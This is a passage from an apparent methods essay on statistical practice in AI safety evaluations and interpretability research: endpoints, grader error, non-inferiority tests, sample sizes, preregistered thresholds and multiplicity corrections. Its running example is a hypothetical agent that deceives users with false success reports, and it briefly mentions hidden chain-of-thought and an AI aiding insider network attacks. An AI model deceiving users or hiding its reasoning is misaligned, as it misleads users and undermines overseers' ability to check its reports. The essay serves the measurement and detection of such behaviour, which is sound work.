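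Continuous scores use more of the data than a pass/fail threshold does and typically need fewer runs to detect a change, but they are harder to interpret. A mean severity of 0.7 could mean that 7% of conversations scored 10 or that 70% scored 1. The choice of metric can also change rankings. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Claude Opus 4.7 did best on both the failure rate and the severity score, but Llama 4 Maverick came second on the failure rate and GPT-5.5 came second on severity. For most safety claims, the share of conversations above a stated severity is the better primary endpoint, with the mean as secondary, provided the evaluators can justify the threshold they chose, such as 5 rather than 4.

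The grader is also part of the endpoint. In a review that Heneghan and colleagues cite, assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated odds ratios by 36% compared with blinded assessors. Model graders are easy to blind, but they make systematic errors. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of honest conversations, even a perfectly honest agent will score about 2%, and the company can't show a rate below 1%. If the grader instead misses 30% of deceptions, a measured rate below 1% shows only that the true rate is below about 1.4%.

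Human graders are slower and more expensive than a model, so it makes sense to have them check a sample of the model's verdicts, concentrated where errors matter most. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends oversampling cases near the line between a safe answer and a failure to refuse, because small shifts in that line change the failure rate a lot. The plan should also specify which grader's verdict is primary. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how much safety is lost with a cheaper way to run language models, makes one automatic grader primary and uses another only as a second opinion.

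### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

A conventional drug trial tests the assumption that the drug does nothing. If the trial is too small, the drug's maker usually fails to show that the drug works. When the claim is "no worse than before," the same test makes the claim easier to support with a small study, because with little data almost any increase in harm is non-significant.

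In the deception example, the persistence rate rose from 2% to 3%, or from 10 to 15 of 500 conversations. The p-value is about 0.31, so the company could truthfully report no significant increase. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from -0.9 to +2.9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a slight improvement and also with a rate that has more than doubled.

*PresenceBench* (2026) tests whether language models adapt to a user's state. Models told to follow the adapted policy had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, compared with 1 in 72 without that instruction. The difference was not significant (p = 0.116), and the interval for the difference ran from -0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. *PresenceBench* appropriately calls the result hypothesis-generating and does not claim that the policy made models more or less safe. A less careful developer could have reported the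 same data as "no significant effect on safety."

The remedy is a non-inferiority test. The evaluators fix a margin, the largest worsening they will still accept as "no worse," and start by assuming that the new model is worse by at least that much. They reject this assumption and make the claim only if the upper confidence limit for the worsening falls below the margin. *SafeStart* uses a margin of 3 points and a one-sided 5% test. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of question answering, uses a margin of 0.25 either way on a scale from 0 to 5. One comparison gave an interval of 0.00 to +0.13, which establishes equivalence. Another gave -0.63 to +0.05, which extends beyond the margin, so the paper reports only that it detected no regression.

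Careless work is more dangerous in a non-inferiority test. The FDA warns that when patients in both groups stop their treatment or take other medicines, the groups can look more alike, which favors a finding of non-inferiority. Crashed runs have the same effect in AI evaluations if evaluators count them as safe. Suppose the true rates of unsafe behavior are 2% and 4%, and half of all runs crash. The measured rates are then 1% and 2%, so an increase of 2 percentage points is measured as 1.

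Two models will also appear equally safe if the test can't elicit the behaviour. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, to measure how often the procedure detects that ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

### How many runs it takes

Evaluators may want to put a ceiling on one model's failure rate or to compare two models, and the second takes far more data.

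If a model's true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So about 300 runs with no failures rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n runs without a failure. Medical statisticians popularised the rule in 1983 to stop doctors from reading "no complications so far" as "no risk" (*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, 2026).

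If the model fails even once in 299 runs, the evaluators can't rule out a 1% failure rate. Allowing one failure raises the required number of runs to 473, and the evaluators have to choose that number beforehand because adding runs after a failure changes the test's error rate. To have a good chance of passing, the model also needs a failure rate well below 1%. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, while one that fails once in 200 has a 22% chance, although its rate is also below 1%.

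Rarer failures take many more test runs to rule out. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Rare failures still matter because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, large-scale use can turn low-probability events into certainties. At ten million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 produces 100 failures daily. For the rarest harms, Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

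For the comparison, suppose the old agent's persistence rate is 2%, the new agent's is truly the same, and the company wants to show that it is no more than 1 percentage point worse. The number of runs per agent is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (2 × 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 3,360

The first number in brackets sets the one-sided 5% error rate, and the second gives a 90% chance of success. The middle term is the combined variance of the two rates. The denominator is the square of the margin, so reducing the margin from one point to half a point quadruples the number of tasks required, to about 13,400. Even with the one-point margin, the company's 500 tasks would give it about a 30% chance of supporting its claim if the two agents were equally honest.

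Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because only the tasks on which the agents differ add noise to the comparison. If half of each agent's failures are on tasks that both fail, about 1,700 tasks are enough. The analysis then has to treat the results as pairs, as *SafeStart* does.

### When runs share prompts

Both calculations assume independent runs. Evaluators often run each prompt several times or make dozens of variants from one template, and such runs tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect,

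1 + (m - 1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different prompts) to 1 (always the same result). If 300 runs come from 30 prompts, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about 158 independent runs, and a correlation of 1 leaves 30. The correction is only approximate. Kaur advises against putting the reduced number into the exact formula for a ceiling and prefers a model that represents the clustering directly.

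Extra runs of the same prompt are still useful for finding failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at the least random sampling setting, and concluded that three or fewer runs per prompt can't establish that a model is free of failures. But evaluators need new prompts to generalise to new situations. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in the 40 scenarios of the benchmark on which it came first. Since the scenarios are the independent units, the benchmark's own upper limit on its failure rate is 8.81%, however many times the model ran each one.

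Kaur says the unit is unclear in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts had produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can work out that probably between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) has a workable method for comparisons. It translates and rewords each harmful request many times, so it estimates the margin of error by resampling whole families of related prompts rather than single rows.

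### Justifying the threshold

Arithmetic alone can't determine whether a ceiling of 1% or a margin of 1 point is acceptable, because that also depends on what the false statements are about. At a million conversations a day, a 1-point increase means 10,000 more deceived users daily. The company might accept that if the false statements are about the formatting of a spreadsheet, but probably not if they are about whether a backup exists.

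Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, start from the decision that depends on the test. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack the infrastructure they work on. Gekker and colleagues derive the threat from this decision, then identify the ability that would make the most difference to such an insider, which is moving from machine to machine inside a network. They set the threshold at moving through the network without standard security software noticing, because that is the point where the ability becomes dangerous. They want experts to argue about the threshold during design, so that the experts can agree during the evaluation on whether the model has crossed it.

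The cost of a mistake can also determine how much evidence to demand. Kaur derives the rule

τ = 1 / (L × O)

where L is how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, and τ is the factor by which the evidence has to multiply those odds. A regulator who puts L at 100 and starts from even odds needs evidence that cuts the odds a hundredfold. To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, that takes 915 clean runs. People will disagree about L, but if they disagree before the test, the result can't influence them.

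Developers' safety policies rarely specify a primary metric. Anthropic published the first policy with capability thresholds in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks. The thresholds are mostly described in words. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. As MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains, the company's assessment depends on whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them, and relies heavily on tests with human participants. To use acceleration as an endpoint, a policy would have to state how much counts as meaningful.

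A safety threshold isn't much use if the report doesn't explain the metric behind it. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) records groups of 8 to 10 participants, with and without the model, whose plans graders scored against a rubric. In the system card, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Ho and Berg noticed that this baseline was 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. That might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but the card gave neither the range of scores nor the reason for the factor of five. Some of the rubric may have been too dangerous to publish, but Anthropic could have safely published the range.

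Other threshold decisions rest on a comparison with another model. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is a strong argument as long as the verdict on Mythos 5 was right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable "overall" than Claude Fable 5. That claim is harder to check without a rule for combining the tests. Comparisons can also allow small declines in safety to add up. If each new agent's deception rate may be 1 percentage point higher than the last, the rate can rise from 2% to 7% over five releases even though every release passes its test. A fixed comparator or an absolute ceiling prevents this.

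Thresholds can legitimately change as people learn more about a threat. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and the last revised a capability threshold. It publishes the old versions with their dates, so readers can check which threshold was in force when the company tested a model.

### Can one number stand for safety?

Many evaluators would object to choosing a primary metric at all, because an agent can be honest and still break into networks, and an excellent average can coexist with one catastrophic failure. Anthropic's conduct supports this objection. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, which no primary endpoint would have captured. *Section 2*, a summary of part of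 the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar shift in Anthropic's policy, with less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

The objection is right about safety as a whole, but a primary endpoint is used to decide only one claim. Even if the agent passes the deception test, the company can still hold it back because of what it did in a network. Medicine also judges treatments on more than one outcome. Heneghan and colleagues cite a recommendation that summary tables in systematic reviews list up to seven outcomes that matter to patients. They also describe the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which lowered blood glucose in a well-conducted trial but later came off the market in the European Union because it increased cardiovascular events.

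Even when every endpoint is fixed in advance, someone still has to weigh the separate claims, and if they choose the weights after seeing the results, they can reach the verdict they prefer. One way to limit this is to state beforehand which failed claims would block a release. An unplanned discovery of serious harm should still be able to stop a release, but a claim that failed its test should not pass because of an unplanned good result.

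## Choosing and fixing metrics in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers can rarely check an explanation directly, whereas an evaluator who suspects an agent of lying can compare its answer with the log of its actions. If a researcher claims that a dozen components of a network produce its false success reports, nobody has a list of the true components to check the claim against. Researchers therefore score the explanation by a proxy, such as how much the behaviour changes when they disable those components. The proxy partly defines what counts as a correct explanation, so a researcher who chooses it after seeing the results is also choosing the standard of success.

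### Activation patching and a toy example

When a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations. Activation patching tests which activations matter by copying some of them from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Researchers first give the model a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. They then give it a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". Finally, they repeat the corrupted prompt but replace one component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

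A patch often changes the model's output only partially, so researchers need a metric for how much it changed. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. To get probabilities, it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose there are only three possible answers, and one of them, A, is correct for the clean prompt.

| Run | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
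|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Patched | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The usual score is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)

The A-minus-B logit difference is 3 in the clean run, -3 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, so patching recovers 5/6, or 83%, of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Other common metrics give very different results.

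| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 3 | -3 | 2 | 83% |
| Probability of A | 94.6% | 4.7% | 1.8% | -3% |
| Top answer is A | Yes | No | No | 0% |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 2.70 | 3.86 | -43% |

The patch left A's logit unchanged but pushed B's down and C's up, and the model now answers C with 98% probability. The logit difference compares only A and B, so it misses the change in C. The probability of A measures how likely the model is to give the correct answer. KL divergence measures how far the full set of probabilities is from that of the clean run, and the patch increased it.

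These numbers are all correct, but they support different claims. The logit difference is the right metric for whether the component helps the model tell A from B, while the probability or the top answer is right for whether the component can restore the correct answer. A researcher who hasn't fixed the claim can report that the component "recovers 83% of performance", and few readers will ask about C.

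Probabilities are also flawed because they can make the same change in a logit look tiny or huge. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both logits and probabilities because they provide complementary information.

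### Patching metrics in real models

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of metric matters in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. Earlier researchers had proposed that the model looks up a fact when it processes the last token of the subject (a token is a word or part of one). To test this, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching at the last token with the effect at the subject's middle tokens. When they corrupted prompts by swapping in another subject, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. When they added random noise to the subject instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which tokens mattered more depended on the metric.

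Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Earlier work had found two such components in the smaller GPT-2 when it completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Both were attention heads, which move information between tokens. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted prompts by swapping names, the logit difference detected both heads, but probability detected only one because of a floor effect. The corrupted prompt had already reduced the probability of the right name to about 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most that much, and detection required a fall of 0.027.

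Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference and advise against probability. This is good advice for finding components that separate two answers, but the toy example shows why it isn't enough for every claim.

### Circuits that score above 100%

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers think carries out a particular task inside a model. To test one, they usually ablate everything outside it, replacing those activations with uninformative values, and measure how much of the model's performance survives. They call this measure faithfulness. The best-known circuit, for the "John and Mary" task, kept a reported 87% of the full model's logit difference.

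Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods. They varied whether they replaced activations with an average over many prompts or with values from a single other prompt, whether they cut whole components or only the connections between them, and whether they did so at every token or only at the tokens the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The original hypothesis described the circuit as a set of connections at particular tokens, and the method that best matched this description gave a median score well above 100%. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

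Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on the first and 1 on the second. Averaging first gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%. On the real circuit, averaging the per-prompt percentages also gave much higher scores, and a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

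The correct circuit can itself depend on the ablation, so these differences are not just errors in measuring one true circuit. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny models compiled from a known program, which supplied a reference circuit. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on these models. The reference circuit included a connection that carried only the position of each token. Replacing its activations with zeros destroys that information, but replacing them with values from another prompt does not, because positions are the same in every prompt. The search methods had used the second kind of ablation but were judged by the first. When the search and the evaluation used the same ablation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. A plan that specifies "faithfulness" as its metric therefore also needs to specify the ablation.

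MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, splits faithfulness into two metrics. One rewards circuits that do the task as well as possible, so a score above 100% is good. The other rewards circuits that behave like the full model, so a score of 120% is as bad as one of 80%. Researchers therefore have to say which kind of circuit they are looking for.

### Sparse autoencoders and their benchmarks

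A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each item, called a feature, stands for one recognisable concept, such as baseball. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, but neither goal guarantees that the features mean anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely large dictionary could in principle reconstruct everything with one feature at a time without explaining anything.

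Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight metrics, and the rankings conflicted. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, did best on five of the metrics but slightly worse than some other designs on reconstruction, the measure most developers had been trying to improve. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and made individual features easier for a language model to describe, but for most designs they made it harder to isolate a concept in a few features. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that combining the metrics into a single score would require arbitrary weights.

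In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who co-wrote the original benchmark paper, audited six of the benchmark's evaluations, including one added after publication. Two performed poorly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has wrongly learned to use one attribute to predict another, such as gender to predict profession. It deletes the features most linked to gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, as if an untrained one were better.

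Chanin also tested the metrics on artificial data whose true features were known. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. The metric's correlation with true quality was +0.65 when it deleted 10 features and -0.64 when it deleted 500, so a setting that a paper might mention in an appendix reversed the meaning of the score. Matryoshka's five wins included both of these metrics, so the evidence for its lead is weaker than it seemed.

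The audit also shows that a developer with a new autoencoder variant could probably find some metric and training seed on which it ranked first. When Chanin compared four very different autoencoders, the metrics broadly agreed on the ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. With four variants of one design, which is closer to what developers usually compare, the correlation was 0.08, meaning the rankings were almost independent. On several metrics, each of three training seeds produced a different winner.

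The audit used one real language model for most of its analysis, and it couldn't test two of the evaluations on artificial data. Even the most reliable metric, which uses small classifiers trained on autoencoder features for 113 datasets, had difficulty distinguishing similar autoencoders.

A second dispute concerns steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with 500 concepts for each task. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any rating is 0. A response that never mentions the concept but gets 2 on the other two ratings therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary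 average would give it 1.33. Asking the model to include the concept worked best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or detecting concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) respond in *Steering LLMs?* that the autoencoders had been tested unfairly. They used labelled data to pick and name features, instead of relying on a language model's descriptions, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, but still lost to prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the same scoring rule but tested features that had matched a label well, whereas Wu and colleagues started from a sample of concepts. The claim that some features steer well is different from the claim that autoencoders can steer towards a given concept, and both can be true.

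### When explanation methods disagree

This difficulty is older than language models. Many methods explain a model's decision by ranking the inputs that mattered most, and they often give different rankings for the same decision. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. They interviewed data scientists about what they counted as a disagreement, turned the answers into metrics and used them to compare six popular methods on four datasets.

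Suppose one explanation method ranks income, debt and age as the most important inputs to a loan refusal, in that order, and another ranks debt, income and postcode. They share two of their top three inputs, so their feature agreement is 67%. No input has the same rank in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0%. The measured disagreement therefore also depends on the choice of metric. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods frequently disagree, and that the data scientists they surveyed often resolved disagreements with ad hoc rules, such as preferring a familiar method.

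Agreement between two methods wouldn't prove their explanations right, since both can share a flaw. But if a study will rely on one method, naming it beforehand at least stops the researcher from choosing the most convenient explanation.

### Studies that froze their thresholds

In 2026 several interpretability papers fixed numerical thresholds before measuring. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that when a researcher says "this head does X" without a threshold, a sceptical reader can't distinguish a real discovery from a story fitted to noise. If the claim has to meet a stated threshold, the researcher can't quietly replace it with a weaker claim.

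In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models to find out whether the frequency of supporting examples in the training text decides which rules survive. One model learned and then lost the rule that "she" should be preferred to "he" after phrases like "Sue cried because". It got 94% of such test items right at step 925 of training and almost none by step 3,500. Li and Sreedhar also tracked an internal metric, the model's average preference for "she" over "he" in log-probability. They recorded 42 predictions in advance.

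| Predictions about | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the amount of training data (pilot) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which rules survive | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Models from other laboratories | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The exact frequency needed | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| What happens inside the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing the supporting examples | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Putting examples back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The same test on the rule for "a" and "an" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
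| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The last column contains the paper's most useful idea, which is that a prediction is unscoreable if the measurement fails a check specified in advance in the plan. For example, the internal metric doesn't count in a run where the preference for "she" was never clearly positive, and a test doesn't count if the edited training text damaged unrelated abilities. One of the predictions Li and Sreedhar voided under this rule would otherwise have passed.

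Their record also shows how hard it is to fix everything in advance. For the "a" and "an" test, they predicted that other abilities would stay unchanged "within noise", but they defined that as 0.05 either way only when they scored the prediction. The observed values were so close that the definition hardly mattered, but in another study it could have. Their registered method of counting examples also missed a whole class of girls' names in the web text. A simpler count fitted the results better, but they reported it as descriptive and left testing it to models they had trained but not yet examined.

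In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a small model that answers questions about cause and effect. On some problems, the model follows a misleading correlation even though a probe can read the true causal structure from its activations. Xun asked whether locating this unused information is enough to make the model use it, and wrote down in advance which sentence the paper would print for each outcome.

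The search for the information succeeded. Transplanting activations at the best site restored 89% of the target behaviour, against a threshold of 50%, although only 48 of 608 problems met the conditions for this test. Steering the model to use the information failed under the registered threshold, which required the pull towards the misleading answer to fall from 0.382 to 0.08 or less. The strongest version of the intervention reduced it to 0.264. Someone who chose the metric afterwards could have reported that steering cut the error by 31%.

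In an earlier version, a detector decided when to intervene. Xun initially recorded that the intervention had disturbed the model without helping, but the detailed logs showed that the detector had never fired in the 2,400 cases that needed it, so there had been no intervention. Registering the threshold led to the correct verdict but didn't stop Xun from explaining it wrongly.

### What such registers prove

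A record with 12 failures is good evidence that the researchers didn't publish only their successes. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports a similar mix for its original study, with 7 of 14 predictions confirmed, 4 failed and 3 split. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) found the opposite of what it was meant to support. A fixed plan helps here too, because readers might otherwise suspect that the researchers had adjusted the analysis until a surprising result appeared.

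These records are weaker evidence about timing. Li and Sreedhar keep their plan in their own repository, and Xun keeps the file hashes in a private log that was released with the paper. In both cases, readers have to trust the dates unless an independent service recorded them. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) states that no third party certified its timeline. None of the records can show how many unregistered pilots came first.

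A count of passed predictions also doesn't measure how well a theory is doing. Several of Li and Sreedhar's predictions concern the same few training runs, so they can pass or fail together, and a researcher can raise the total by adding easy predictions. The two main studies used models with 11.5 million and 25.7 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. The studies show that fixed thresholds are practical in interpretability, but not that these thresholds were the right ones.

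### Explore on one model, confirm on another

Researchers can separate the search for an explanation from its test. Suppose a researcher thinks that the old agent from the deception example keeps an internal record of having failed a task, and that this record influences whether it reports the failure. The researcher can try any layer, metric or ablation on the old agent. After finding a promising result, the researcher writes a plan for testing it, then runs the test on the new agent with new tasks.

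| Choice | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim | A direction in the activations marks failed tasks and influences the agent's reports |
| Finding the direction | The probe's training code, the rule for choosing a layer and the number of examples |
| Primary metric | Change in the false-success rate on failed tasks |
| Ablation | Set the activations along the direction to their average over all tasks, at every token of the report |
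| Baseline | Ablate 100 random directions in the same layer in the same way |
| Random-model control | Train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights |
| Decision rule | The rate changes by at least 5 points and by more than it does for 95 of the random directions, and the probe beats the control by at least 10 points |
| Validity check | If ablation makes more than 2% of reports unreadable, the result is unscoreable |

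The plan fixes the method for finding the direction rather than the direction itself, because another model's activations have a different layout. It also replaces a continuous metric with a rate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* generally recommends continuous metrics such as the logit difference, but describes accuracy as a good fit for confirmation, because researchers ultimately care whether the model gets the question right.

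The random-model control guards against metrics that reward structure in the text. A probe might recognise failed tasks from error messages in the prompt, which even an untrained network passes along. If a probe on the random model does nearly as well, the result is weak evidence about what the agent learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on randomly initialised language models produced features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Chanin cites another study in which autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on several standard tests.

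Researchers with only one model can hold back part of it for testing, as Jørgensen and Hansen did when they developed their method on layer 32 and left layer 17 untouched until the test. This is a weaker check than a second model, but much better than none. Researchers who do use a second model should also specify in the plan how they will interpret a failure on it. Matryoshka's advantage on spurious correlation removal disappeared in a smaller model, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly for the metric to work. That explanation may be true, but it is more convincing if the plan includes a check for it.

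Researchers can still report later analyses if they label them honestly. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) marks each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or post hoc with a rule written before the result. The last category is helpful in interpretability, where one experiment often suggests the next within hours.

### Is the field too young for fixed metrics?

Some researchers would object that nobody yet knows what a good explanation of a neural network looks like, so fixing metrics now would lock in bad ones. Chanin's audit supports this objection. A team that had registered targeted probe perturbation as its metric in 2025 would have learned very little by following its plan.

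This is a strong argument against one official metric for the whole field, but a plan binds only one study, and the next study can use a better metric. Fixing a metric in advance also makes its failures easier to see. Li and Sreedhar discovered that their counting method was broken because they had committed to it and had to explain two failed predictions. If they had been free to switch, they might have moved to the simpler count and never mentioned the original method.

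Chanin's tests suggest three checks before committing to a metric. The metric's score should stay nearly the same when researchers rerun it with another seed and should improve as training proceeds. The metric should also rank a known correct answer above the alternatives. If no available metric passes, the researcher can publish the work as exploratory, but a safety team should then not rely on it to claim that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive.

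## Adjusting for several metrics at once

Even when evaluators fix their metrics in advance, testing several of them raises the chance of a false finding, a problem known as multiplicity. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 23%. Statisticians have developed several procedures for lowering that chance, and the same data can support one finding or four, depending on the procedure.

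Suppose the company retrains its agent and compares it with the old one on fresh tasks. All five metrics improve, with hypothetical p-values of 0.004 for the false-success rate, 0.011 for the judge rate, 0.020 for mean severity, 0.034 for the human rate and 0.21 for the persistence rate. Without correction, the company would claim four improvements.

### Three corrections on the same five results

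The Bonferroni method divides the 5% allowance by the number of tests, so each p-value has to fall below 0.05/5, or 0.01. Only the p-value for the false-success rate does. If a metric hasn't really changed, its test has a 1% chance of a false finding, so the chance of at least one false finding in five such tests can't exceed 5 × 1%, or 5%. This holds however the metrics are correlated.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but keeps more findings. The company sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3 and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and claims no finding for that metric or any after it.

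Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a looser procedure in 1995. Its thresholds are one fifth of 5% for the smallest p-value, two fifths for the next, and so on up to the full 5% for the largest. The company starts with the largest p-value and works down until one meets its threshold, then claims that finding and every finding with a smaller p-value.

| Metric | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
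|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-success rate | 0.004 | 0.010, pass | 0.010, pass | 0.010, pass |
| Judge rate | 0.011 | 0.010, fail | 0.0125, pass | 0.020, pass |
| Mean severity | 0.020 | 0.010, fail | 0.0167, fail | 0.030, pass |
| Human rate | 0.034 | 0.010, fail | Already stopped | 0.040, pass |
| Persistence rate | 0.21 | 0.010, fail | Already stopped | 0.050, fail |
| Findings kept | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

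Holm's thresholds get looser at each step, but the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%. Suppose three of the five metrics haven't really changed. When the company makes its first false claim, all three are still on the list, so the threshold at that step is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of their three p-values falls below 0.05/3 by luck is at most 3 × 0.05/3, or 5%. The same argument works for any number of unchanged metrics.

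The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of claimed findings that are false. Averaged over many evaluations, at most 5% of the company's claimed improvements would be false, but the chance that a particular set of four contains a false one can be higher than 5%. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

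Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg differ most when a plan includes many metrics that are sure to improve. Suppose a company tests 50 metrics, of which 45 are certain to improve and five independent ones haven't changed. Under Holm, the chance of a false claim about any of the five is at most 5%. Under Benjamini–Hochberg it is about 21%, because an unchanged metric's p-value only has to fall below 0.046 (46/50 of 5%). Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore better suited to finding candidates that will be retested, and Holm to claims that decide a release.

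*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests for reasoning that a model doesn't write out, reports results under both the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections. Seven of its sixteen main comparisons were significant before correction and six after Holm. The one that lost significance was a negative control, where a positive result would have been a false alarm. In a larger set of 63 tests on maths problems, 84.1% to 90.5% were significant before correction. That range was the same under Benjamini–Hochberg but fell to between 65.1% and 84.1% under Holm.

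### Order, gates and shares of the 5%

The three corrections treat all metrics alike. The FDA's 2022 guidance on multiple endpoints also describes procedures that take each endpoint's importance into account. The FDA still listed that guidance as final in July 2026, and its draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) refers drug companies to the guidance for multiplicity.

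In a fixed sequence, the company declares an order, tests each metric at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. The company keeps four findings if the persistence rate comes last but none if it comes first, because its p-value of 0.21 fails the test and testing ends. The thresholds need no adjustment, since any false claim requires the first metric on the list with no real change to pass by luck, which has a 5% chance.

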